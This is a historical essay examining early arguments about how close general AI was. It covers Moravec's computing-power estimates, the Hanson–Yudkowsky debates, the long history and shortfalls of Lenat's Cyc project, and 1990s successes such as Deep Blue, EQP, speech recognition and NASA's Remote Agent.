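Moravec argued from history that slow computers had held AI back. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Bostrom concluded that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the earlier decades, and that the cause of its failure was now gone.

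Hanson asked why, in that case, funders should not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have put them only about seven years ahead, and that the political fallout would probably have cost the field 90% of its money. In his simple model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have enough computing power for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each have it in year 14. But though he was among the most optimistic researchers about hardware, Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

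Hanson replied that the model still did not include the number of trials needed or the cost of each. He added that if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing speed was the limit there. They had chosen subjects limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers might not help with those. Moravec thought these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only conscious thought, when most human skill is unconscious and needs both great speed and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly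 received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power was the main limit for the time being.

Włodzisław Duch, who worked on neural networks in Poland, recalled that the fifth-generation computer project had promised huge numbers of logical inferences per second and that "not much came out of it". He said that speed was necessary, but so was the right structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, with a thousandth of a human's brain, could achieve human intelligence. The example supports the need for scale, which Duch had already accepted, but leaves the question of structure open.

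### Could good design replace computing power?

Yudkowsky at first treated hardware as a serious obstacle. In his June 1999 reply to O'Regan, he wrote that he had to make sure there was "an Internet capable of running it". He feared that chip makers would slow down because everyday programs no longer used all the speed that new chips could supply. His remedy was "scalable software", which gives better results, not just faster ones, when it has more computing power. He named Deep Blue and Eurisko as examples. He wanted to put such software into word processors and accounting programs so that customers would keep paying for the hardware he would one day need.

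By January 2000 Yudkowsky had dropped the idea of running the finished AI across the internet, largely because it might provoke public protest or regulation. *The Plan to Singularity* said that once the program was ready, the Institute might be able to run it on its own computers, or might rent a supercomputer for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If no existing machine was adequate, the team would continue its research and try again on the next one. Yudkowsky hoped that a compiler able to understand code would lead to supercomputers with a billion processors, but the plan did not depend on them.

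On 27 May 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the major constraint was likely to be "software, not hardware". He expected the AI to become good enough to take off using the whole internet, then on the fastest supercomputer a month or two later, and then on whatever machine the team had developed it on after another month or two. If that machine were a cluster of a hundred 500-MIPS computers, a top supercomputer would have about 60 times its power, on Moravec's figures for 1998. To go from the supercomputer to the cluster in a month or two, the AI would have to halve the computing it needed every five to ten days. Yudkowsky cited no program that had improved at that rate.

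There was some evidence that a program could do a brain's work with less computing. Moravec rated a person's ability to do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so even a very slow computer beats a brain at arithmetic. Yudkowsky described code as an AI's native domain, which suggests that programming resembled arithmetic in this respect. If it did, a seed AI might need little computing power for programming, its most important task. Moravec also thought that the brain's slow components limited the methods it could use, and that robots with fast processors could use better ones.

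Moravec's estimate already included much of the saving from good design. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, specified 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) of "efficient computation". This allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, so his figure assumes programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons achieve together. Bostrom's upper figure is a thousand times higher because it assumes no such shortcut, which accounts for roughly all of that difference. Anyone who expected to need far less than Moravec's figure had to find a further saving. Bostrom thought advanced optimisation might achieve one, but that the minimum was probably not much below 10^14.

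Bostrom also pointed out that unless researchers could work out efficient replacements for these groups of neurons without first building a whole brain, they would learn how to reduce the computation needed only after they had human-level AI. A seed AI faces a similar difficulty, since it has to run on the available hardware before it can make itself more efficient.

The history of working programs gave little support to the idea that a small team could make up for slow computers with a clever design, because extra computing power had been replacing human design in fields such as chess and text reading. According to Moravec, chess programs reached the world championship through a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. He also observed that hand-crafting gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS programs that learned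 their settings did better than "overburdened programmers". Early text readers, for example, used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned from samples.

Dan Clemmensen, who had given Yudkowsky the idea of a self-optimising compiler, argued in the commentaries that the hardware might already be affordable. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could match one of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors, so less than $6,000 of chips would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for other tasks too. Human-level AI would then, he argued, be "merely" a matter of programming. Even if he was right about the chips, the machine would have had only a thirtieth of the power that Moravec estimated was needed. Moravec replied that general-purpose processors tended to catch up with special hardware.

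### What the estimates left open

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain and within the period Bostrom had predicted. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. According to Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*, Yudkowsky later used Moravec as an example against this kind of forecast, because Moravec's earlier prediction for 2010 had been almost exactly right about processing power.

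None of these calculations considered whether anyone would know what software to run. Bostrom dealt with that separately, offering "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. In 2008 he said that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it a probability below 50%. Kurzweil said in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) that far fewer people doubted the hardware than when his book came out, but that some still doubted the software.

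A correct program can run on slow hardware if the machine has enough memory. Moravec noted that vision programs that would need 10,000 MIPS to run at a useful speed had already done their task in about an hour at 10 MIPS. He estimated that a mouse's brain is equivalent to about 100,000 MIPS. A 1,000-MIPS computer could therefore have run an equivalent program at a hundredth of normal speed, and the supercomputers of 1998 could have run it faster than a mouse thinks. Anyone who knew how to write a general mind could have tested a small one without waiting for the 2020s.

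## What did the Cyc project show?

By the time Yudkowsky and Goertzel made their claims, one team had already spent more than a decade trying to build general intelligence by hand. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project (the name comes from "encyclopedia") in 1984, after Eurisko had stalled, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The project became a company, Cycorp, in 1995. Cyc was the largest attempt of its kind, so its progress was relevant to whether a small team could write a mind.

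### The plan of 1984

Lenat told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he had noticed almost every branch of AI "hitting the same brick wall", because its programs lacked common sense. The commercial successes of the time were *expert systems*, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists in one field, but they failed badly outside that field. For example, a medical program told about reddish spots on a rusty car might diagnose measles.

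In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed giving programs the knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge fails. A doctor in that position tries more general knowledge, and then analogies with unrelated subjects, such as thinking of an infection as an enemy to contain. A program could do this only if it held a great many facts about many subjects.

Cyc's developers expected its existing facts to make new ones easier to add. Somebody entering "tiger" could copy the entry for "lion" and change what differed. They expected Cyc to do part of this work itself later. For example, once it had matched medicine to warfare, it could take a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy, suggest a medical counterpart, and fill in most of the details.

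Lenat (1995), in a later article also titled *CYC*, argued that a program needs common sense before it can read, so it cannot first get its common sense by reading. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", for example, readers know who "they" are because they know something about police and demonstrators. Lenat thought machine learning had the same difficulty, since learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. The only solution he saw was to "prime the pump" by writing about a million axioms by hand. He expected that Cyc would then begin to collect more knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s, and would run its own experiments once it had caught up with human knowledge.

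The first source was a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 short articles. The researchers sorted the articles into about 400 kinds and planned to encode one of each kind themselves. Lightly trained staff would then encode the rest by copying and editing those examples. The researchers estimated that this would take the staff about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day.

Lenat and colleagues also said what would count as failure, which Yudkowsky's documents of 1998 to 2001 rarely did. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They expected that number to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand; otherwise, the knowledge base might "explode in size". They said they should rethink the entire project if, after a few years, they were not close to encoding one article of each kind.

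Two sentences show why the work was so large: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To reach the same conclusion, Cyc needed facts such as these: people react only to events they know about, news of famous people travels widely, and enemies take an interest in each other. The team also drew up a tree of human goals, including curiosity and the wish to seem important, to explain why anyone would pass the news on.

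### From a fact to a conclusion

Cyc first stored its knowledge in *frames*, records with labelled slots like those in Eurisko. The frame for coke, the fuel, said that it was grey, hard compared with other solid fuels, and used in smelting. A slot holds a simple relation well, but it is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, or for a statement about what somebody believes. By 1995 Lenat's team had moved to a language based on formal logic. An *assertion* is a single statement in that language. Suppose the knowledge base contains three:

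1. Bread is a kind of food.
2. This loaf is bread.
3. Food is not drink.

The program can infer from the first two assertions that the loaf is food, and then use the third to conclude that it is not a drink. If nobody has entered the third assertion, or something that implies it, the program can't reach that conclusion however long it searches.

Most everyday facts have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except in the dark or during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and puts each in one or more contexts, which list the assumptions behind it, such as adequate light. Cyc can then store "you cannot see anything" in a context of total darkness without contradicting the assertion about noses. To use an assertion from another context, it must also bring over any assumptions the two contexts do not share. When assertions point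 to different conclusions, Cyc compares the arguments for and against.

A general method of inference was too slow when it had a million assertions to choose from. The team gave up the guarantee of finding every valid conclusion and wrote specialised reasoning modules, each fast at one kind of problem. Cyc had two kinds of representation with their own modules in 1986, twenty by 1990, and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 Cycorp switched off the most general module because the system ran faster without it.

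### Forecasts and spending

Lenat attached dates to many of his expectations.

| Forecast made in | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A desk encyclopedia encoded within about ten years | By 1990 the team had turned from what articles state to what they leave unstated |
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Cyc had a small number of corporate and government customers |
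| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading | About a million hand-written axioms in 1995 |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years | In a 2006 test, about half of the sentences that Cyc produced from English text were correct |
| 2001 | Internet volunteers would add 10 million assertions in 2002, and Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007, with 100 million | About 15 million assertions in total in 2015 |

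In the early 1980s Lenat thought a million axioms would be enough for Cyc to begin acquiring knowledge on its own. By 1991 he expected to need about 10 million facts. When Cyc reached its first million, people still had to enter almost everything.

Cyc had taken about a hundred person-years by 1995. By 2002 it had cost $60 million, about $25 million of it from the US military. At roughly $100,000 per person-year, $60 million would pay for 600 person-years, four times the 1985 estimate for the encyclopedia. The knowledge base held about 1.4 million assertions in June 2001, at an average cost of about $43 each.

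*Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) listed Apple, Kodak, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense among Cyc's sponsors. The known uses were modest by comparison. The search engine Lycos used Cyc to work out which meaning of a search term a user intended, and the drug company Glaxo used it to manage a thesaurus of pharmaceutical terms. In 2003 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave Cycorp $0.7 million towards his "Digital Aristotle", a planned tutoring program. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

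### Pratt's visit and the Pentagon's test

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with a list of questions for Cyc. In June 2001 Hal Finney, who had challenged Yudkowsky about the codic cortex, posted a summary of Pratt's report to the Extropians list. According to Finney, Cyc had about half a million rules at the time of the visit but lacked some very basic knowledge. Its rules included that bread is food, but it could not infer that bread is not a drink, because nobody had entered the rule that food and drink normally exclude each other. It had facts about hunger and starvation but nothing connecting them. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it recorded that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue.

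Pratt hardly got to his prepared questions, which were far too hard for Cyc. Stanford Magazine later reported his view that Cyc's knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. *CYC: Building HAL*, a slightly kinder account on a University of New Mexico website, calls the visit very impressive if one regards Cyc as an experiment, but says that the program was a bit unstable and worked only within a narrow range.

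This was one short session with one visitor, and Cyc may have done better on other subjects. But the facts it lacked were not obscure, and a program without them is probably not close to reading an encyclopedia by itself. Finney also thought it a bad sign that, as far as he could find, Lenat's team had not invited Pratt or anyone else back to see how much Cyc had improved.

A test in July 1998 went much better for Cyc. The Pentagon gave the teams behind Cyc and about a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult data to program into them, then asked complicated strategic questions. Cycorp claimed, and a newspaper repeated in 2001, that Cyc scored higher than all the other systems combined. The test was probably part of High Performance Knowledge Bases, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA in which Cycorp was then taking part.

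Hanson called this strong evidence that Cyc was much better than its competitors, assuming the Pentagon had run the test in good faith. Finney thought the result was consistent with what Pratt had seen. Cyc was good at combining facts once somebody had entered them, and its staff had many years of practice at entering them. The 1998 test gave them time to enter the relevant material, so it measured the team as well as the program. Pratt had asked about things nobody had prepared for him, which is a better test of common sense.

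The knowledge base had nearly tripled in size since 1994, but Finney did not think three times the coverage would have made a qualitative difference to what Pratt saw. He also wasn't sure the two counts were comparable, because the team had cut the database to a quarter of its size shortly before the visit by removing redundancies.

Lenat called the number of assertions in Cyc a "red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. It had a thousand specific rules, such as "Surgeons are doctors", and one general rule that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. Without the general rule, it would have needed about a million more specific rules, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". The size of the knowledge base was therefore a bad measure of progress, both for Lenat's critics and for his own forecasts.

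### What Hanson and Yudkowsky took from it

In his 1998 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that progress comes from many small insights, and cited Lenat's turn to collecting knowledge as support. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc "has failed all its major goals". He wrote that common-sense knowledge might be important, but that it "obviously can't be implemented as a semantic net", a network of labelled concepts joined by labelled links. He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed when he tried to use many smaller ones.

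Yudkowsky was right about the main goal, because Cyc had not begun to learn by reading on the promised date. But "all" was too strong, because by 1998 the team had a working language, tools that let dozens of people edit one knowledge base, and prototypes that could find impossible entries in a personnel database, such as an employee hired before birth. His diagnosis was also out of date, because Lenat had moved beyond simple networks of frames for some of the reasons a critic of semantic nets would give. Yudkowsky could still object that a logical sentence about bread is no more connected to real bread than a labelled link is. Cyc had no senses, and its founders had deliberately excluded perceptual knowledge such as visual scenes.

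Hanson's use of Cyc had a different weakness. He was arguing that AI improves through many small insights into how to build it, but a fact such as "Bread is food" is not an insight into how to build a mind. Cyc might have needed a hundred million such facts and still have depended on one or two large ideas about how to use them. Cyc's reasoning modules are better evidence for Hanson, because the design itself progressed by accumulation. Lenat believed that intelligence needed no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure, yet his team went from two modules to more than a thousand because no single method was fast enough.

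By 2001 Hanson was defending Cyc in more measured terms. In remarks Finney quoted, he said it was "probably still a long way off" from having most of common sense, but was probably much further along than any other project. He added that if Pratt thought better measures of progress were so important, Pratt could create some, and that if Cyc eventually succeeded, the rest of the field should have to explain why it had not helped. Finney answered that nobody could know in advance which approach would work, so researchers were right to try several. He accepted that Cyc might be ahead of its rivals, but wanted to know whether it was far enough along to be useful at applying common sense.

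At Webmind, Goertzel and his colleagues had to decide how much knowledge to give their own program. Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recalled late-night arguments about how to import ready-made linguistic knowledge, because the team worried that the kind of hand-entered knowledge Lenat saw as the foundation for learning could also obstruct the program's ability to learn for itself.

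### Lenat's defence

Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023), a notice of his death, quotes his view that anyone with a 2 to 10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. At those odds, Cyc could have been a good bet even though it would probably fail. But his forecasts with specific dates sounded far more confident, and a sponsor who read only those would have thought the risk was much lower.

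He also argued that Cyc would be useful before it could read, because it could link databases that used different names for the same thing and catch typing errors that produce a real word, such as "sock" for "dock". This claim held up fairly well, since customers kept paying. But a tool that connects databases could earn money for decades without getting any closer to general intelligence.

### Cyc since 2001

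Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free subset of the knowledge base, and Lenat hoped that the public would help to extend it. The public contributed far fewer assertions than expected, and the company withdrew OpenCyc in 2017. Cycorp had meanwhile found work in intelligence and medicine. A database on terrorism, which ran from 2004 to 2008, held more than 200,000 assertions, and a lightly trained specialist could add up to 100 an hour. By contrast, Lenat's team had estimated that a single rule of common sense took about 80 minutes to work out, enter and test. Adding facts that people had already written down was thus much faster than adding the unwritten ones that Cyc was meant to capture.

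In *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat gave Cyc's "doneness" as one reason for selling it more widely. He said most of what was left to add belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. The article described a system at the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors search for suitable patients for clinical studies by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". Lenat later said that the system had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This is the best evidence that a general store of knowledge saves work in a new field, though the figure is Lenat's own. It isn't evidence that Cyc could read, because in the version that Cycorp and the clinic described in 2010, users phrased their questions in restricted English and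 then picked the intended meaning from the program's suggestions.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked on common-sense reasoning, did not object to Lenat's aim. But he wrote in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that even many specialists in knowledge representation shared this opinion. Researchers who needed facts about the world used Wikipedia or free databases such as WordNet, and very few outside the company used Cyc. Davis did not think anyone had shown that the neglect was deserved. People had written Cyc's assertions by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true, and the main uncertainty was how much was missing. Outsiders could not easily find out, because the program was hard to use and Cycorp had published very few examples of its reasoning. Thirty years after the first paper,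 Davis asked whether encoding the 400 sample articles was still a goal and how close the company was to reaching it.

Davis proposed that a team of four or five experts spend several months testing Cyc's coverage on different kinds of problems. For each failure, they would ask whether Cyc lacked the relevant fact, had it but could not reason from it, or favored a wrong answer. This would have given Hanson and Finney the measurements they lacked in 2001. Davis pointed out that the team would need Cycorp's cooperation.

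Cycorp was still defending its method in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), which argued that machine learning finds correlations and not causes, needs large amounts of data, and cannot explain its results, and that Cyc avoided all three problems. By then Cyc had tens of millions of rules. But in his last paper (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat acknowledged that the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard often understood ordinary language better than Cyc did. Cycorp's staff were still checking every new axiom by hand.

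Later judgements differ in tone more than in substance. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and asked how to encode and use it. He placed Lenat's answer, statements of logic, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and Leibniz. Yuxi Liu was harsher, describing the essay *Cyc* as an obituary for a project that had used 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years without producing any evidence of general intelligence. The programmer Michael Tsai shared the essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) and quoted Liu's verdict that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted "never came".

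### What does Cyc count against?

Cyc counts most heavily against the idea that people can enter facts until a program is able to teach itself. The knowledge base grew to about thirty times the million axioms that Lenat had first thought sufficient, and Cyc still could not read unaided. If Cyc had begun to teach itself, the cost of new knowledge should have fallen sharply. On the totals above, each assertion cost about $43 before 2002 and about $5 after. Cyc's help may explain that drop, but the later work also included many specialised facts that were easy to enter.

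The chatbots also damaged the argument behind the plan. Lenat had said that a program could not learn to understand language unless it started with a large store of common sense. Systems that started without one and learned from huge amounts of text overtook Cyc at understanding language. Matt Gingell's proposal in 2000 to start with a general method of learning had been closer to the truth.

Cyc is weaker evidence against all hand-built AI. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write the machinery of perception and concept formation, not everyday facts. Cyc never tested a design like that, so he could fairly say that Lenat's failure did not count against his design. But he still needed a reason to think this machinery would be easier to write than a knowledge base, and there was little in Cyc's history to suggest this. Cyc ended up with far more reasoning modules than Lenat had planned, and its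 language needed a fundamental redesign several years into the work. Lenat had more experience building such systems than almost anyone, and his predicted dates were still repeatedly wrong, so a designer who had not yet built anything had less reason to trust his own.

Cyc had steady funding for decades and still missed its main goal, so the size of its budget does not explain its failure. Its costs do show that a small team could not supply a mind's knowledge by hand. At Cyc's average cost per assertion up to 2002, the $300,000 that Yudkowsky had hoped for would have paid for about 7,000 assertions. A small team therefore had to write a program that would learn nearly everything for itself, and neither Lenat nor his critics had such a program in 2001.

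## Did recent AI successes show that general intelligence was near?

While Cyc's staff were still entering common-sense knowledge by hand, other AI programs succeeded publicly. In 1996 a theorem prover settled a conjecture that had been open for sixty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 1999 NASA had a program control a spacecraft. Consumers could buy dictation software. People who thought general AI was close could now point to working systems as well as to designs and hardware trends.

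### Who cited the successes, and for what

Moravec, who blamed AI's long stagnation on slow computers, wrote that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting". He cited programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vehicles, as well as machine translation, robots on Mars, the theorem prover and Deep Blue. He concluded that machines would match people at one skill after another, and would reach the hardest, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century. Bostrom quoted a similar passage from Moravec to support his argument that AI's past failure was not evidence against its future success.

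In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil wrote that computers already exceeded human intelligence in many narrow domains, including chess, some medical diagnosis and stock trading. He admitted that they could not describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film or tie a pair of shoelaces. He thought this was partly because computers were still about a million times simpler than a brain.

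None of these three concluded that a small team could build general AI within a few years. Yudkowsky, who expected something like that, had used Deep Blue as an example of a system that does not notice what it sees. The successes therefore supported the builders' short schedules only indirectly, by making it more credible that AI as a whole was making progress again.

### Deep Blue

Many people had treated chess as a test of general intelligence. In Fortune (2018), Kasparov recalled the expectation that a machine's victory over the strongest human player would be "the dawn of artificial intelligence". He had held a strong version of this view himself in 1989, when he easily won a two-game match against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). He said then that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best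 books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible.

Deep Blue chose its moves by *tree search*. It listed its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on, as far ahead as time allowed. It then scored each final position, worked backwards assuming that each side would make its best move, and played the move that led to the best score it could force. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books, reported that IBM claimed to use about 8,000 factors in the scoring, including the mobility of the pieces and the position of the pawns.

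At 200 million positions per second, the machine could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. A typical position offers about 40 moves, so looking 14 half-moves ahead (seven by each player) would mean examining

40^14 ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 positions,

which would take over four million years. Chess programs avoid nearly all this work by skipping lines that cannot affect the decision. Once the program finds that a move loses the queen, for example, and it already has a better one, it need not examine the other replies. According to Kurzweil, each extra half-move then multiplies the work by only about five. Since 5^14 is about 6 billion, Deep Blue could look 14 half-moves ahead in about half a minute, and Moravec gave 14 as its average depth.

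Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4 to 2 in their first match, in 1996. In May 1997 he lost to an improved machine by 3½ to 2½, his first defeat in a competition match. He won the opening game, lost the second, drew the next three and resigned the sixth. The second game made the deepest impression. A 1997 essay on the Washington Examiner website said that grandmasters would have taken the machine for a great human player, and called the game a flash of "the terrors to come". Kasparov spoke of an "alien intelligence" and worried that people behind the scenes were feeding it strategic ideas. Moravec considered Kasparov the best possible judge, and argued that the evidence for a mind is in a machine's performance, not its makeup.

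Deep Blue's builders did not claim it was intelligent. They gave it a large database of openings and endings, and tuned its scoring of positions with help from grandmasters. Its special chips (256 by Moravec's count, 512 according to Tech Monitor) descended from a 1970s chess machine with circuits arranged like a chessboard. Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS applied only to chess; for other tasks the machine had about 1,000 MIPS.

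The match did support forecasts based on measured progress. About ten years earlier, Kurzweil had noticed that the best chess programs were gaining 45 rating points a year while the best humans were hardly improving, and had predicted a computer champion in 1998. He was off by one year. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that it would take ten years, and were off by 29. Kurzweil could do better because chess has a rating scale, on which computers had risen from about 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700. General intelligence had no such scale, so nobody could say how far the machines of 1997 had come or how fast they were improving.

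### Theorems, dictation and driving

The theorem prover, EQP, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer at Argonne National Laboratory. It proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins about Boolean algebra, the algebra that underlies logic circuits. A theorem prover starts from axioms and derives new statements by fixed rules until it reaches its goal. People have to choose the problem and write the axioms and the goal in the program's formal language. According to Moravec, the proof gave mathematicians who examined it an impression of creativity, as Deep Blue had given Kasparov.

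Five weeks at 50 MIPS comes to about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's own estimate, a human brain does that much computing in a second and a half. The problem had defeated mathematicians for sixty years, yet solving it took little computing power, so a machine's success at a task people find hard is poor evidence that it is close to a human mind. Kurzweil similarly observed that proving theorems and playing respectable chess had turned out to be easy for machines, while skills that any five-year-old has, such as telling a dog from a cat, had proved elusive. This counts against treating a chess victory as a sign that common sense would soon follow.

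Speech recognition was closer to an everyday skill. In 1992 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. Kurzweil wrote that by 1999 such systems could handle up to 60,000 words, and that he was dictating his book to a notebook computer. These programs represent speech by a *Markov model*, a table of probabilities for which sounds follow one another, and look for the words most likely to have produced the recorded sound. Researchers chose this structure, but Sphinx II set the probabilities itself from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so people had built in much less than they had for Deep Blue. But the program learned only how words sound, and could transcribe a letter about a funeral without any information about what death is.

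Moravec pointed to long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) reports that Ernst Dickmanns's car drove more than 1,000 kilometres near Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris in 1994. A program that follows a road has to keep finding it in a changing image, and Moravec estimated that this takes about 100 MIPS of computing power. By his conversion, that is equivalent to the 100,000 neurons of a housefly. On his scale, automated driving was therefore evidence that computers had reached the level of insects, which was progress but still far from human intelligence.

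### Remote Agent

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test technologies too risky for ordinary science missions. One of them was Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft with little help from Earth. Several writers compared it with HAL, the thinking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Before the launch, FlightGlobal described it as the nearest thing yet to HAL. LeBouthillier (1999), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent Architecture*, thought NASA was heading towards capabilities like HAL's. Early in 2001, somebody reposted CNN's *The Real HAL* (2001) to the Extropians list. The article described the probe as able to "think for itself", but said that no computer yet had HAL's abilities.

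Controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed commands. SpaceDaily's *Truckin' With Hal In Deep Space* (1999) explains that they instead gave Remote Agent high-level goals, and the program formed its own plan. To photograph an asteroid at a certain time, for example, the program has to work out which steps are needed, such as stopping the engine, turning the craft and switching on the camera, and in what order. It then issues the commands and checks whether the equipment responds. Such a program finds faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of how the equipment should behave, and engineers have to write that model.

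The test of Remote Agent began at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. The probe was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission. Remote Agent was meant to command the probe for 48 hours. It did so for most of a day and dealt correctly with a simulated instrument failure. Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999) reported that at 7 the next morning the team noticed it had not shut down the ion engine as expected. Parts of the program were still running, but the component that issues commands had stopped. The team ran a second experiment later that week. On 23 May the mission's chief engineer wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) that the tests had accomplished 100% of their planned objectives.

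This was a real achievement, since no AI program had commanded a spacecraft before. But the team had written the objectives and chosen which failures to simulate. The unplanned failure was in Remote Agent itself, and people noticed it. The program could diagnose an instrument because engineers had given it a description of how the instrument should work. A seed AI would need the same kind of knowledge about its own code, and there was no sign that Remote Agent had it.

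Not all aerospace engineers were impressed. In May 2001, members of the Extropians list discussed a JPL announcement about AI software that would command a mission. Doug Jones, a rocket engineer at XCOR Aerospace, wrote that he had learned to discount about 75% of NASA's claims of novelty. He pointed out that various fields had used fault-tolerant control software for quite some time. A FlightGlobal writer considered the Deep Space 1 test an advance but still called an intelligent spacecraft "the stuff of science fiction".

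### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought computer chess had taken a wrong turn. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned a great deal because it breeds quickly and is easy to study. A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who breed flies to race, which would produce some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

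McCarthy complained that chess programs had abandoned or never acquired methods that people use. A person considers only a few promising moves. Early programs were designed to do this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 programmers relied on computing power to examine every move. (McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.) An early Soviet program could recognise that a move was bad because it resembled one that had failed in a similar position. Programmers dropped that method too, and the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each before combining them, whereas chess programs treated the board as a whole.

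McCarthy argued that harder problems need all three abilities. Go offers up to 361 moves at a time, and programs played it badly because nobody knew how to make them divide up the board. He also imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. Humans would play almost as well as before, but programs built on the methods of 1997 could not search deeply enough. This is a better objection than saying that chess is only one game, because it identifies what a general mind would need and explains why Deep Blue could win without it.

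McCarthy also kept the same standards after Deep Blue won. In a draft, McCarthy (1989) had already complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business, and that Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. IBM did not follow up its victory this way. Kasparov later wrote in "The Chess Master and the Computer," in *The New York Review of Books*, that the company had the publicity it wanted and quickly shut the project down. By then he thought Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

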